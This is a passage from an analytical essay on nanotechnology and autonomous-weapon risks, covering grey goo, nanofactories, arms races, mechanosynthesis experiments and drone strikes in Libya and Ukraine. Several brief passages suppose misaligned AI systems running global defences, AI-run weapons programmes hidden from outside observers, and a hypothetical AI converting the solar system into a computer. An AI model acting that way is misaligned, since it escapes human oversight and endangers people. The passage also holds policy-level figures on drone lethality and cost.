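Freitas concluded that 20 months would be "plenty of advance warning to mount an effective defense." Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to see. Slower ones might escape thermal detection but would need many years, during which living things would partly grow back. He estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year to outpace that regrowth.

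But the warning would come late in the growth. A kilogram of machines that copies itself every 100 seconds, at 100 MJ per kilogram, gives off a million watts, so the machines would reach the 4 °C limit at a total mass of about ten million tonnes. Starting from a single replicator, and ignoring spreading time, they would reach that mass in under two hours. As Freitas points out, they would have consumed only a tiny part of the biosphere by then, but defenders would have to find and destroy ten million tonnes of machines. He wanted satellites to monitor the Earth continuously in infrared to detect hot spots earlier.

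Some of his other scenarios allow much less time. In one, replicators live in the air on sunlight and carbon dioxide and multiply until they block out the sun. He calculated that a single machine could lead to total darkness in two days. Sunlight would dim by 1 percent, about the smallest change that instruments of the time could detect, only three and a half hours before total darkness. He expected air sampling to find the machines sooner. He added that they would stop multiplying exponentially once they began to shade one another, which would let defenders catch up.

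Deliberate attacks worried him more than accidents, especially attacks by machines that multiply unnoticed, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. He thought defenders would have several advantages while the attacking machines were still multiplying. Defenders could build large numbers of machines beforehand, those machines would not have to spend resources copying themselves, and disabling a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one. Once the attackers started destroying, only the advance preparation would remain a full advantage.

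Freitas estimated that checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring nanomachines. Their total volume would be only about a thousand cubic metres, but they would have to work inside every living thing. Bill Joy called a shield of this kind "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it." Freitas and Merkle answered that a ban on the research would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who might build defences. Ray Kurzweil argued in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that the defensive machines would eventually have to self-replicate too, to keep up with more sophisticated attackers. If he is right, the defences would carry some of the same risk as grey goo.

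Freitas also assumes that the "policing authorities" want to stop the replicators. A system that samples soil, air and sea around the world and responds within hours would have to be largely automatic, and in an AI-dominated world AI systems would run it. Those systems might be misaligned, or they might obey the ruler who released the replicators. In either case, independent scientists could still detect the replicators early by measuring the warming, but they could not stop them without defensive machines of their own.

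### Why an accident is unlikely

By 2004 Drexler thought the public was worrying about the wrong danger. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarizes *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he had just published with Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank. The paper argues that a factory about the size of a desktop printer, with nanoscale parts inside, could do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently than free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a reason to take on the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", though he accepted that physical law does not rule it out.

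In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, the Center explained that a free-living replicator would have to fit five abilities into one tiny package. It would need to move around, shield itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a full set of instructions with a computer to read them, break down whatever it found into usable ingredients, and build copies from those ingredients. Factory machinery needs only the last ability and stops working when removed from the factory, so an accident would somehow have to supply the other four.

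Drexler and Phoenix wanted molecular manufacturing to go ahead, and Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had held back research, so they had a motive to play down the danger. Their argument that accidents are unlikely is still persuasive, because it depends on how factories work, not on anyone's good intentions. Freitas had reached the same conclusion four years earlier, while arguing for an international moratorium on the most dangerous research.

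Their case against deliberate release is weaker. The Center saw almost no military or commercial value in grey goo, but it thought a blackmailer might find a use for it. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, like the people who release computer viruses for the thrill of it. An argument from incentives applies only to actors whose incentives are known. Bostrom's hypothetical system, which turns the solar system into a calculating device, would have a use for anything that converts matter quickly, though it might well choose factories for the efficiency reasons Drexler gives.

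### Factories and ordinary weapons

Phoenix and Mike Treder, who co-founded the Center, described the factory scenario in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They distinguished it from most present-day nanotechnology, such as the nanoparticles in sunscreen, which they thought carried only familiar industrial risks. A "nanofactory" weighing a kilogram or more would turn simple chemicals into its own weight of products within hours, and one of those products could be another nanofactory. They guessed that a factory could take as little as a few days to duplicate itself and everything it needed to run, but said this was speculation without detailed designs.

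The products would cost very little because making them would require hardly any labour or scarce equipment. Phoenix and Treder expected the raw material to cost perhaps a few dollars per kilogram. They estimated that production would use about 200 kilowatt-hours (720 MJ) of energy per kilogram, seven times what Freitas assumed for grey goo. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy would add about $20 per kilogram.

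These figures weaken the price objection to Turchin's model of human extinction by drones. If each drone weighed 100 grams, ten billion of them would weigh a million tonnes, and the energy to make them would cost $20 billion, a fifth of the budget Turchin allowed. One kilogram of factory could grow into a million tonnes of factories in 30 doublings, which would take three months at three days per doubling.

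Energy would limit this growth, as heat limits grey goo. The last of those doublings would draw about 1.5 terawatts for three days, roughly two-fifths of the electricity the world now generates. Phoenix and Treder thought nanofactories could build their own solar collectors, but other governments would surely notice collectors on that scale. A smaller arsenal would be much easier to hide. The five million drones that might kill a million people, if one in five succeeded, would weigh 500 tonnes. Nanofactories that had already been built could make them with about four days' output from one large power station.

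Phoenix and Treder also thought it plausible that a briefcase full of devices much smaller than any present-day drone, none of which could copy itself, might kill a large share of an unprotected stadium crowd. They offered this as a rough lower bound on what the technology might do, but it remains an informed guess because they knew of no detailed published study of such weapons.

However, they thought new kinds of weapons might arrive only as fast as programmers could write the code for them. Adding a motor to a computer design is much easier than controlling that motor in a working robot, so they expected software to take up most of the effort. This limit was more reassuring in 2008 than it would be in an AI-dominated world, where AI systems would write the code.

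### Arms races and the loss of trade

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland explained why cheap, fast production might lead to war even if nobody wanted one. He considered two rivals with roughly equal technology and resources. An arms race between them is unstable if getting ahead brings a large advantage, and a crisis is unstable if striking first brings one. He thought molecular manufacturing would create both kinds of instability.

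In his arms-race argument, Gubrud supposed that the basic machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, so a country's disadvantage would roughly double with each generation it fell behind. A country that started an hour late would be four generations behind and outnumbered 16 to 1. He thought that even a ratio of a few to one might convince the country ahead that a first strike would succeed. Each side would therefore be under pressure to start building as soon as it suspected the other had. The race would slow only when both began to run out of materials and energy, perhaps within hours.

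With Phoenix and Treder's doubling time of a few days, the same 16-to-1 gap would take nearly two weeks to open. The side that was behind would still be in danger, but diplomats would have time to talk and intelligence agencies to check what was happening.

Gubrud expected crises to be most dangerous in places that nobody owns, such as the oceans and near-Earth space, where the rivals' machines would mingle. As their numbers grew, the distance between opposing machines would shrink, and so would the time needed for a surprise attack. He compared this with the Cold War, when missile submarines could survive by hiding in the ocean, which reassured both sides that neither could win by striking first. Vast numbers of tiny sensors would make hiding such submarines impossible.

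He also thought the technology could weaken nuclear deterrence by giving whole populations deep shelters and making interceptors cheap. Nuclear states might respond by building far more warheads. World stockpiles peaked in the tens of thousands in the mid-1980s, and he could easily imagine totals in the millions.

Gubrud considered it very unlikely that countries able to multiply their arsenals cheaply would hold back for long, but his own account of the Cold War gives a reason to doubt this. He wrote that the superpowers could probably have made several times as many warheads without intolerable strain, and did not because they had no reason to. He could answer that the ten-thousandth warhead adds almost nothing to a threat of total destruction, whereas in a war between machine armies the side with more machines tends to win. Restraint would then depend on whether nuclear weapons still deterred,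 and he was least sure about that.

Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, argued that mutual nuclear deterrence and trade had together prevented a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing threatened both. Countries that could make everything they needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with their neighbours. Nanotech arms programmes would be harder to track than nuclear ones, and more countries might have them, so no government could be sure how strong its rivals were. Treder conceded that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but he thought it could also tempt them to strike first. He also warned that the technology might lead to coups and civil wars.

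Trade has been an unreliable safeguard against war, since the European powers that went to war in 1914 were among one another's main trading partners. Losing it might therefore matter less than Treder feared. Self-sufficient countries would also have less reason to fight over oil, a possibility Treder himself raised and then rejected.

Later writers have been less sure that the military effects would be bad overall. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) assessed the likely effects of molecular manufacturing across society. They judged that it would help with nuclear disarmament but worsen violence by rogue actors. They thought it would probably do more good than harm, mainly because it might solve climate change, but they could not quantify the effects and drew no firm conclusion.

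Gubrud's argument would hold even if molecular manufacturing turned out to be impossible. He wrote that people, not materials or technology, set the scale of industry and war, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". If AI could replace them at every stage, a leader could order the resulting war machine into action "without delay or resistance". A fully automated economy could also, in principle, copy itself by building more of its own factories, though much more slowly than nanomachines would. Gubrud dismissed engineered plagues as weapons against such an enemy because its war machine would not need a living population behind it. He listed mass deportation and genocide among the grimmer futures he foresaw for people whose work nobody needed.

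## Laboratory evidence on whether such nanomachines can be built

No laboratory has built either a nanofactory or a non-living machine that can copy itself from simple chemicals. But researchers have assembled small structures a few atoms at a time, folded DNA into moving parts and designed new proteins by computer. Their results can be compared with the speeds and error rates that Freitas's replicators and Phoenix and Treder's factories would need.

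### Building with single atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a fine tip about a nanometre above a surface and maps the surface by measuring the current that leaks across the gap. It can also move atoms, and IBM researchers used one to spell out the company's name. Those atoms only rested on the metal beneath, whereas molecular manufacturing has to form strong chemical bonds at chosen points. This is difficult with an ordinary tip because the operator seldom knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged.

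CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has found a way around this problem. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team scattered tall molecules over a silicon surface and lowered a blunt, flat-ended silicon probe towards them. Each molecule then acts as a tip that images the probe's flat end and can react with the atoms there. The team removed single hydrogen atoms from the probe in 27 of 28 trials. They applied no voltage during the reaction, so movement alone caused it, a process called mechanosynthesis.

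The company's researchers have since added atoms as well. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed carbon on silicon two atoms at a time. Their largest pattern is an X made of 18 carbon atoms. They also lengthened two-atom chains to four atoms, a structure nobody had reported before. Between 84 and 97 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the step. One pattern takes four steps, and at these rates all four would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

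The results were much less reliable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same molecule gave up its carbon there in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead, which limited planned sequences to about five steps. The team then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon, replacing one germanium atom with carbon to strengthen a bond. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, though its true failure rate could still be around 2 percent.

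The company hopes to sell this technology, has filed patents on it and keeps the data behind the silicon experiments private. Freitas and Merkle, who wrote about replicators a generation ago, co-wrote all three papers and are now helping to do the chemistry.

### How far this is from a replicator or a nanofactory

A 2015 review by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, lists the performance that Drexler proposed in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Each device would perform at least a million operations a second, the rate Freitas assumed, and a system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). The best guide to present speeds is *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a microscope can remove about 100 hydrogen atoms a second with atomic precision. Adding carbon is far slower because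 the operators take a new image after every trial approach.

| | Laboratory | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one tool | About 100 hydrogen atoms removed per second | A million operations per second (Drexler) |
| Carbon atoms placed, or atoms in the machine | 18 | About 70 million (Freitas's replicator) |
| Failures per step | 3 to 16 percent when adding carbon | About one in 100 million, without repairs |
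| Tools working together | Usually one | About 5 × 10¹⁵ (one kilogram of carbon in 10,000 seconds) |
| Conditions | Vacuum, at −196 °C or colder | Soil, water and air for a replicator; a factory could be sealed |

The largest gap is in the number of tools. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one microscope tip placing 100 atoms a second would need more than a million times the age of the universe to place them all. Ten thousand such tips would match the speed of one of Drexler's devices. The roadmap's section on faster writing proposes going from one tip to two, and then to arrays of perhaps four or nine that can be replicated.

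The speed of a single tool matters less. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, adds up to about 20 amino acids a second, or only a few hundred atoms. A bacterium can still copy itself in 20 minutes because it has tens of thousands of ribosomes and makes more of them as it grows. John Randall of Zyvex Labs, who wrote the roadmap's section on building with atomic precision, expects engineers to take a similar approach, in which today's instruments would build smaller ones that work in parallel, and those would build even smaller ones. He calls the throughput problem "daunting", and nobody has yet completed the first round.

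The error figure in the table assumes that a replicator needs every one of its 70 million atoms in the right place. If each step places one atom, an even chance of success requires a failure rate of about one step in 100 million. Real machines could tolerate some mistakes and repair others. Researchers who remove hydrogen from silicon can already find a wrong atom in an image and correct the error, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom from one of their patterns. Both repairs were on an exposed surface. A microscope could not reach an atom buried under later layers, so a solid machine would need checking as it grew, which would slow the work further.

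The experiments also depend on tool molecules that chemists make in advance, each of which can donate its carbon only once. Freitas's replicator would have to make its own tools out of leaves, soil or flesh, which none of these experiments tests. A nanofactory has an easier task because people could supply it with purified ingredients, and keeping a sealed box cold or under vacuum would not be very hard.

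### Machines made of DNA and protein

DNA strands assemble themselves, which offers a way around the shortage of tools. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology introduced DNA origami. *Single-Molecule Detection of Optical Signals Using DNA-Based Plasmonic Nanostructures* describes how he folded a loop of 7,249 DNA bases into chosen shapes by adding hundreds of short strands to hold it in shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that a single small batch yields about a trillion copies, and that researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors this way.

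The method positions parts less precisely than a microscope does. Shvydun and colleagues report that a typical flat DNA structure has about 200 attachment points in 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, which is one every six or seven nanometres. Drexler's design requires positioning to a tenth of a nanometre. DNA is still useful at its coarser scale. *A scalable, reproducible platform for molecular electronic technologies* (Helmi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to hold a single molecule between two gold particles, each 60 nanometres wide. Most of the devices assembled correctly.

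DNA machines that move are slow. In *A tunable autonomous RNA-fueled micro-engine*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an engine that folds when it binds a strand of RNA and unfolds when an enzyme cuts up the strand. It runs without outside control and pushes a 500-nanometre-wide particle back and forth, but each switch takes about ten seconds at best. One of Drexler's devices would perform ten million operations in that time. *Enhancing the speed of DNA walkers through soft confinement* notes that DNA "walkers", which step along a track, also remain far slower than the protein motors in living cells.

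Proteins are a more promising material for fast machines, since cells already use them for that purpose. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2022 his group reported designed proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring. Electron microscope images showed the parts resting in several rotational positions, as intended, but no fuel drove them round. Like DNA devices, these proteins work in water and do not build anything.

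### Smalley's fingers and Drexler's ribosomes

The best-known argument over whether molecular manufacturing is possible predates this work. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule, called his two main objections "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

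Smalley's fat-fingers objection is that there would not be room for enough manipulators around a reaction. A chemical reaction involves several atoms near the one that moves, and he thought a machine would have to control all of them at once, using manipulators that are themselves made of atoms. The sticky-fingers objection is that an atom that bonds to a manipulator may not come off. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that the simple answer to when such robots would arrive was "never".

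Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes build complicated products without holding each atom separately. They bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules then react through ordinary chemistry. His machines would likewise guide whole molecules.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the last exchange between the two men. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry but noted that they do it in water. He argued that a machine built on the same principles could make only the kinds of things that living cells make, not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would use mechanical positioning without any solvent. The following June he complained, in a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of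 nanotechnology*, that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

The Ottawa experiments directly show that Drexler was right that these reactions don't need water, since they form carbon–silicon and carbon–carbon bonds at chosen sites in a vacuum. They also weaken the "fat fingers" objection, because one molecule at a time was enough to guide each reaction, and the "sticky fingers" objection, because whether the molecule kept or released its atoms depended on its design. In Cowie and colleagues' work, the molecule almost always released its carbon. Blue and colleagues made a molecule hold on every time by changing one atom.

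However, these are only a few reactions on one well-understood material. Smalley objected to the idea of a machine that could build almost anything, and Drexler says he never claimed that much. Smalley could also have replied that an instrument that fills part of a room, with chemists supplying its parts, is very different from a nanobot. His claim of "never" was too strong for the chemistry, but nobody has yet tested it on a complete machine.

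### Jones's case for soft machines

Richard Jones, a physicist formerly at the University of Sheffield, accepts that nanomachines are possible, because living cells are full of them. But he doubts that good ones would look like Drexler's designs, which have gears, bearings and rigid arms.

Jones argues from the conditions at that scale, where molecules in room-temperature water constantly strike a nanomachine from all sides, its parts bend and jitter, and surfaces tend to stick together. An engineer could try to suppress these effects with very stiff materials, but evolution has produced soft machines that depend on them. Proteins fold by shaking until they reach a stable shape, and molecular motors turn random knocks into movement in one direction. Jones therefore expects more progress from DNA and proteins than from rigid parts. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*,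 an annotated edition of the 2015 review, reports him as saying that artificial systems were unlikely to outperform organisms at the organisms' own tasks.

The effect of heat is easy to estimate. If a part has stiffness k, its typical random displacement x at absolute temperature T is

x = √(k_B T / k)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. To hold a part steady to within a tenth of a nanometre at room temperature, k must be about 0.4 newtons per metre. Cooling the same part to 4 kelvin makes its jitter nearly nine times smaller, which is one reason the carbon experiments took place at that temperature. But Blue and colleagues carried out 100 of their silicon removals at 77 kelvin, where the jitter is only about half what it would be at room temperature, and all of them worked. Heat motion alone may therefore be less of a barrier to rigid machines in a vacuum than Jones's argument suggests.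 Water and stray molecules are a separate problem, which these experiments avoid.

Drexler agreed with Jones about starting with soft, water-based machines. He told the reviewers that he would use these to build stiffer ones and gradually stop using the solvent. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who works with scanning probes, preferred to start with hard materials.

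A sealed nanofactory could keep out the water and dirt that interfere with rigid machines, but a free-roaming replicator could not. If Jones is right, a replicator that worked outdoors would have to resemble a living cell, and it would probably share a cell's limits on food, temperature and speed. Freitas's 100-second copying time would then be very unlikely. Something like an artificial bacterium might still be dangerous, but biology would be a better basis for estimating that danger than Freitas's calculations.

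### Two reviews of the field

Nick Beckstead wrote the Open Philanthropy review after talking to Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone. He disclosed that he had once worked with Drexler. He found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, though the people he interviewed generally thought some form of it was plausible in principle.

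Official bodies have disagreed about whether such nanomachines can be built. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering said fears of uncontrolled self-replication belonged to science fiction and reported no practical experimental progress. Two years later the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but judged that nobody could reliably predict the speeds and error rates of such systems. It recommended funding experiments that might settle the question.

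The Royal Society's remark about experimental progress and Beckstead's finding that nobody was making a focused effort towards the technology are now out of date. CBN Nano Technologies has dozens of researchers and funding from the Canadian government. The Academy's judgement has held up better. Researchers have now measured error rates for a handful of reactions, but these do not show how a factory with trillions of moving parts would perform.

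Drexler and Phoenix told Beckstead that a dangerous or transformative version of these nanomachines might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three interviewees expected it to take longer. Eleven years later no such version exists, though neither of Drexler and Phoenix's conditions was met.

Shvydun and colleagues published their survey in August 2024, before the Ottawa papers. They criticized earlier writers for dwelling on extreme outcomes and ignoring the intermediate steps. They described the field as being at an early stage and scattered across medicine, electronics and catalysis, and they saw scaling up as a huge barrier. The new experiments don't change that last conclusion, because they improve control over single reactions but do little to increase the number of tools.

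The two reviews also define atomically precise manufacturing differently. Shvydun and colleagues include DNA origami and atom-thin coatings, which already exist. Open Philanthropy reserves the term for programmable factories that make large objects, which nobody has built. Reports of rapid progress in the field often refer to work that fits only the broader definition and has little to do with weapons.

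### Whether AI shortens the path

AI has already removed one obstacle, at least for proteins. In 2023 Baker's group tested designs from RFdiffusion, a program that generates protein shapes in much the way that image generators produce pictures. About 19 percent of its designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target worked in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier method. Finding such a protein once meant screening thousands of candidates, but now a few dozen can be enough.

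AI is also taking over some of the work at the microscope. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that finds molecules on a surface, learns by trial and error how to push them, and plans their routes. The system assembled a lattice that imitates graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) deals with another slow job, recognizing molecules and reactions in the images. Skilled operators are scarce, and software that replaces them could keep many microscopes running day and night.

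However, mechanosynthesis depends on slow physical experiments, which may limit how much AI can speed it up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, with mathematics and computational biology speeding up most and fields that need slow or expensive experiments speeding up less. Barrera and colleagues had to heat their silicon for several hours to clean it and then cool the microscope with liquid helium before they could attempt a single reaction.

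Better simulation would reduce the number of experiments needed, but the Ottawa results suggest a limit. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds that could break in their molecule differ in strength by only about 1 percent, too little to predict the outcome with confidence, yet in experiments the right one nearly always broke. Theory did better with the redesigned molecule that removes silicon. The chemists reasoned that a stronger bond would help, and it did. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) suggests that AI systems that run microscopes face a similar difficulty, because the surface can enter states their models do not include.

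Although each experiment is slow, an AI-dominated world could build thousands of laboratories and test many designs in parallel. This would help most with problems that can be solved by trying many options, such as finding a molecule that releases its atom reliably. It would help less with Randall's plan, because each generation of tools has to work before anyone can build the next.

So far, the documented gains from AI are greatest in protein design, which favours Jones's soft machines over Drexler's rigid ones. These gains have not produced a machine that builds other machines, but they weaken a finding in the Open Philanthropy review that a sudden dangerous advance would be very unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field unless there were a secret programme. The people who gave that opinion in 2014 and 2015 were thinking of research at human speed. A programme run mostly by AI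 systems could move faster and would need fewer scientists, leaving outsiders with fewer signs to watch for, such as publications and job changes.

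## What autonomous weapons have done in war so far

Autonomous weapons, unlike nanomachines, have already been used in combat, though their record is short and much of it is disputed. Most claims that an attack drone has chosen and killed people by itself are based on four cases. The table shows what people chose and what the drone chose in each case, and includes Ukraine's far more common self-guiding drones for comparison.

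| Case | What people chose | What software chose | Deaths attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drones, Libya, 2020 | To use them against retreating forces, and possibly each target | Possibly each target | Unclear |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, Ukraine, 2024 | The area, the time and a setting that attacks whatever is found there | Which people and vehicles to hit, if the developer's account is right | Two soldiers |
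| V2U drones, Ukraine, from 2025 | The planned mission | Probably the target, sometimes outside the plan | No reliable count |
| Molniya drones, Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, July 2026 | One particular petrol station | Which object there to hit, probably propane tanks | Three civilians |
| Ukrainian drones with automatic final guidance | The target | The flight path over the last stretch | Many, but no separate count |

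### Two disputed attacks

The Libyan case rests on a short passage in the UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the passage in a casebook entry, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In 2020, Turkish-backed forces allied to the government in Tripoli drove back the rival commander Khalifa Haftar's troops. According to the panel, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

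The word "or" means that piloted drones may have done all the killing. "Remotely engaged" could mean that an operator was in control, and a weapon that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one. The ICRC entry also quotes a press account noting that a person can fly the Kargu-2 manually. The panel reported heavy casualties among Haftar's troops but attributed them to both kinds of weapon together. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel never stated for certain that an autonomous system had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had an obvious interest in denying it, but the panel's wording is too vague to prove the company wrong.

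The account from Bakhmut is more specific but has only one source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. In mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, ten quadcopters reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." New Scientist published the story on 10 June 2026, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarizes it as a test of drones "set to destroy anything in a given area".

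The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. Niles recounts in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the company flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. The front line was under constant fire, so something else could have killed the two men. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, points out in Salon that some reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, in which case they may not have selected their targets independently.

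The two deaths from ten drones match the one-in-five success rate that the earlier cost calculations used for a poorly performing swarm, but a single unwitnessed test can't confirm that rate. The test also provides no evidence that the drones coordinated. They may have been ten separate weapons released together, although Small Wars Journal calls them a swarm.

### Russian drones with no link to a pilot

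Physical evidence exists for Russia's V2U, a small winged attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate first noticed it at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes what Ukrainian specialists found when they took apart captured V2U drones. Drones recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, only cameras, other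 sensors and a small commercial computer able to run image-recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat.

Her most striking example is less certain than that conclusion. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked. Bondar treats this as group decision-making by machines, but a person may have redirected the drones, since those recovered in the two months after the incident still had modems. The drones fly in groups of six or seven and may coordinate by using cameras to recognize distinctive markings on each other's wings, though Bondar says this is an inference from images and cannot be confirmed.

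The best-documented deaths came on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that operators programmed one of the drones to fly to the station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the target by itself, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognize. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded against a wall. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

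The operators chose a civilian site where people were likely to be, and the software steered badly, but neither appears to have picked out these three people. McAuliffe considers this less comprehensive autonomy than the V2U's because the operators had already chosen the site. The weapon could still kill without anyone looking at the scene first.

The evidence that no pilot was involved is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The onboard computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the stored terrain images and the list of objects the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia, which makes the computer, confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. However, those photographs show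 two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nearly everyone who examined the debris was Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western parts in Russian weapons.

Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. In a report four months earlier, she had referred to civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if those people were injured rather than killed, or if nobody had documented their deaths well enough.

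Ukraine is also experimenting with autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until shortly before the Times published its report, said Ukrainian forces had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it. Nobody has reported deaths from those strikes. Ukrainian defence ministry rules require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an attack, so the tests, as he described them, were either an exception or a sign that the rule is weakening.

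### Automatic guidance and the finding that full autonomy was absent

Most AI on Ukraine's drones only steers the last stretch of the flight, after a pilot has flown the drone, found a target and locked on to it. Jamming is usually strongest near the target, so the pilot often loses contact just when accuracy matters most. The software can keep the drone on course after contact is lost.

This kind of guidance raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Bondar based on dozens of interviews in 2024 and early 2025. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target could manage with one or two. One company's guidance module cost $50 to $100.

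At those hit rates, a guidance module cuts the cost of each hit by about three quarters. If an armed drone costs $400 and 15 percent of drones hit, each hit costs about $2,700. Adding a $100 module and raising the rate to 75 percent brings that below $700. The 15 percent rate partly reflects inexperienced pilots, though. Highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, according to the same interviews, so the module might only double their success. The figures come from soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled trial, and a "hit" means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

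CSIS also found in March 2025 that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the technology was not good enough. The Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, reached a similar conclusion that June in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Both seem to conflict with the cases above.

Timing explains some of the disagreement. The V2U had only just entered combat when CSIS published its finding, and the versions without modems appeared more than six months later. Bondar had also interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who were poorly placed to describe a new Russian drone. If the Bakhmut test happened as described, it is a real exception, because it took place the year before. Interviewers could easily have missed a small test that officials did not want to discuss.

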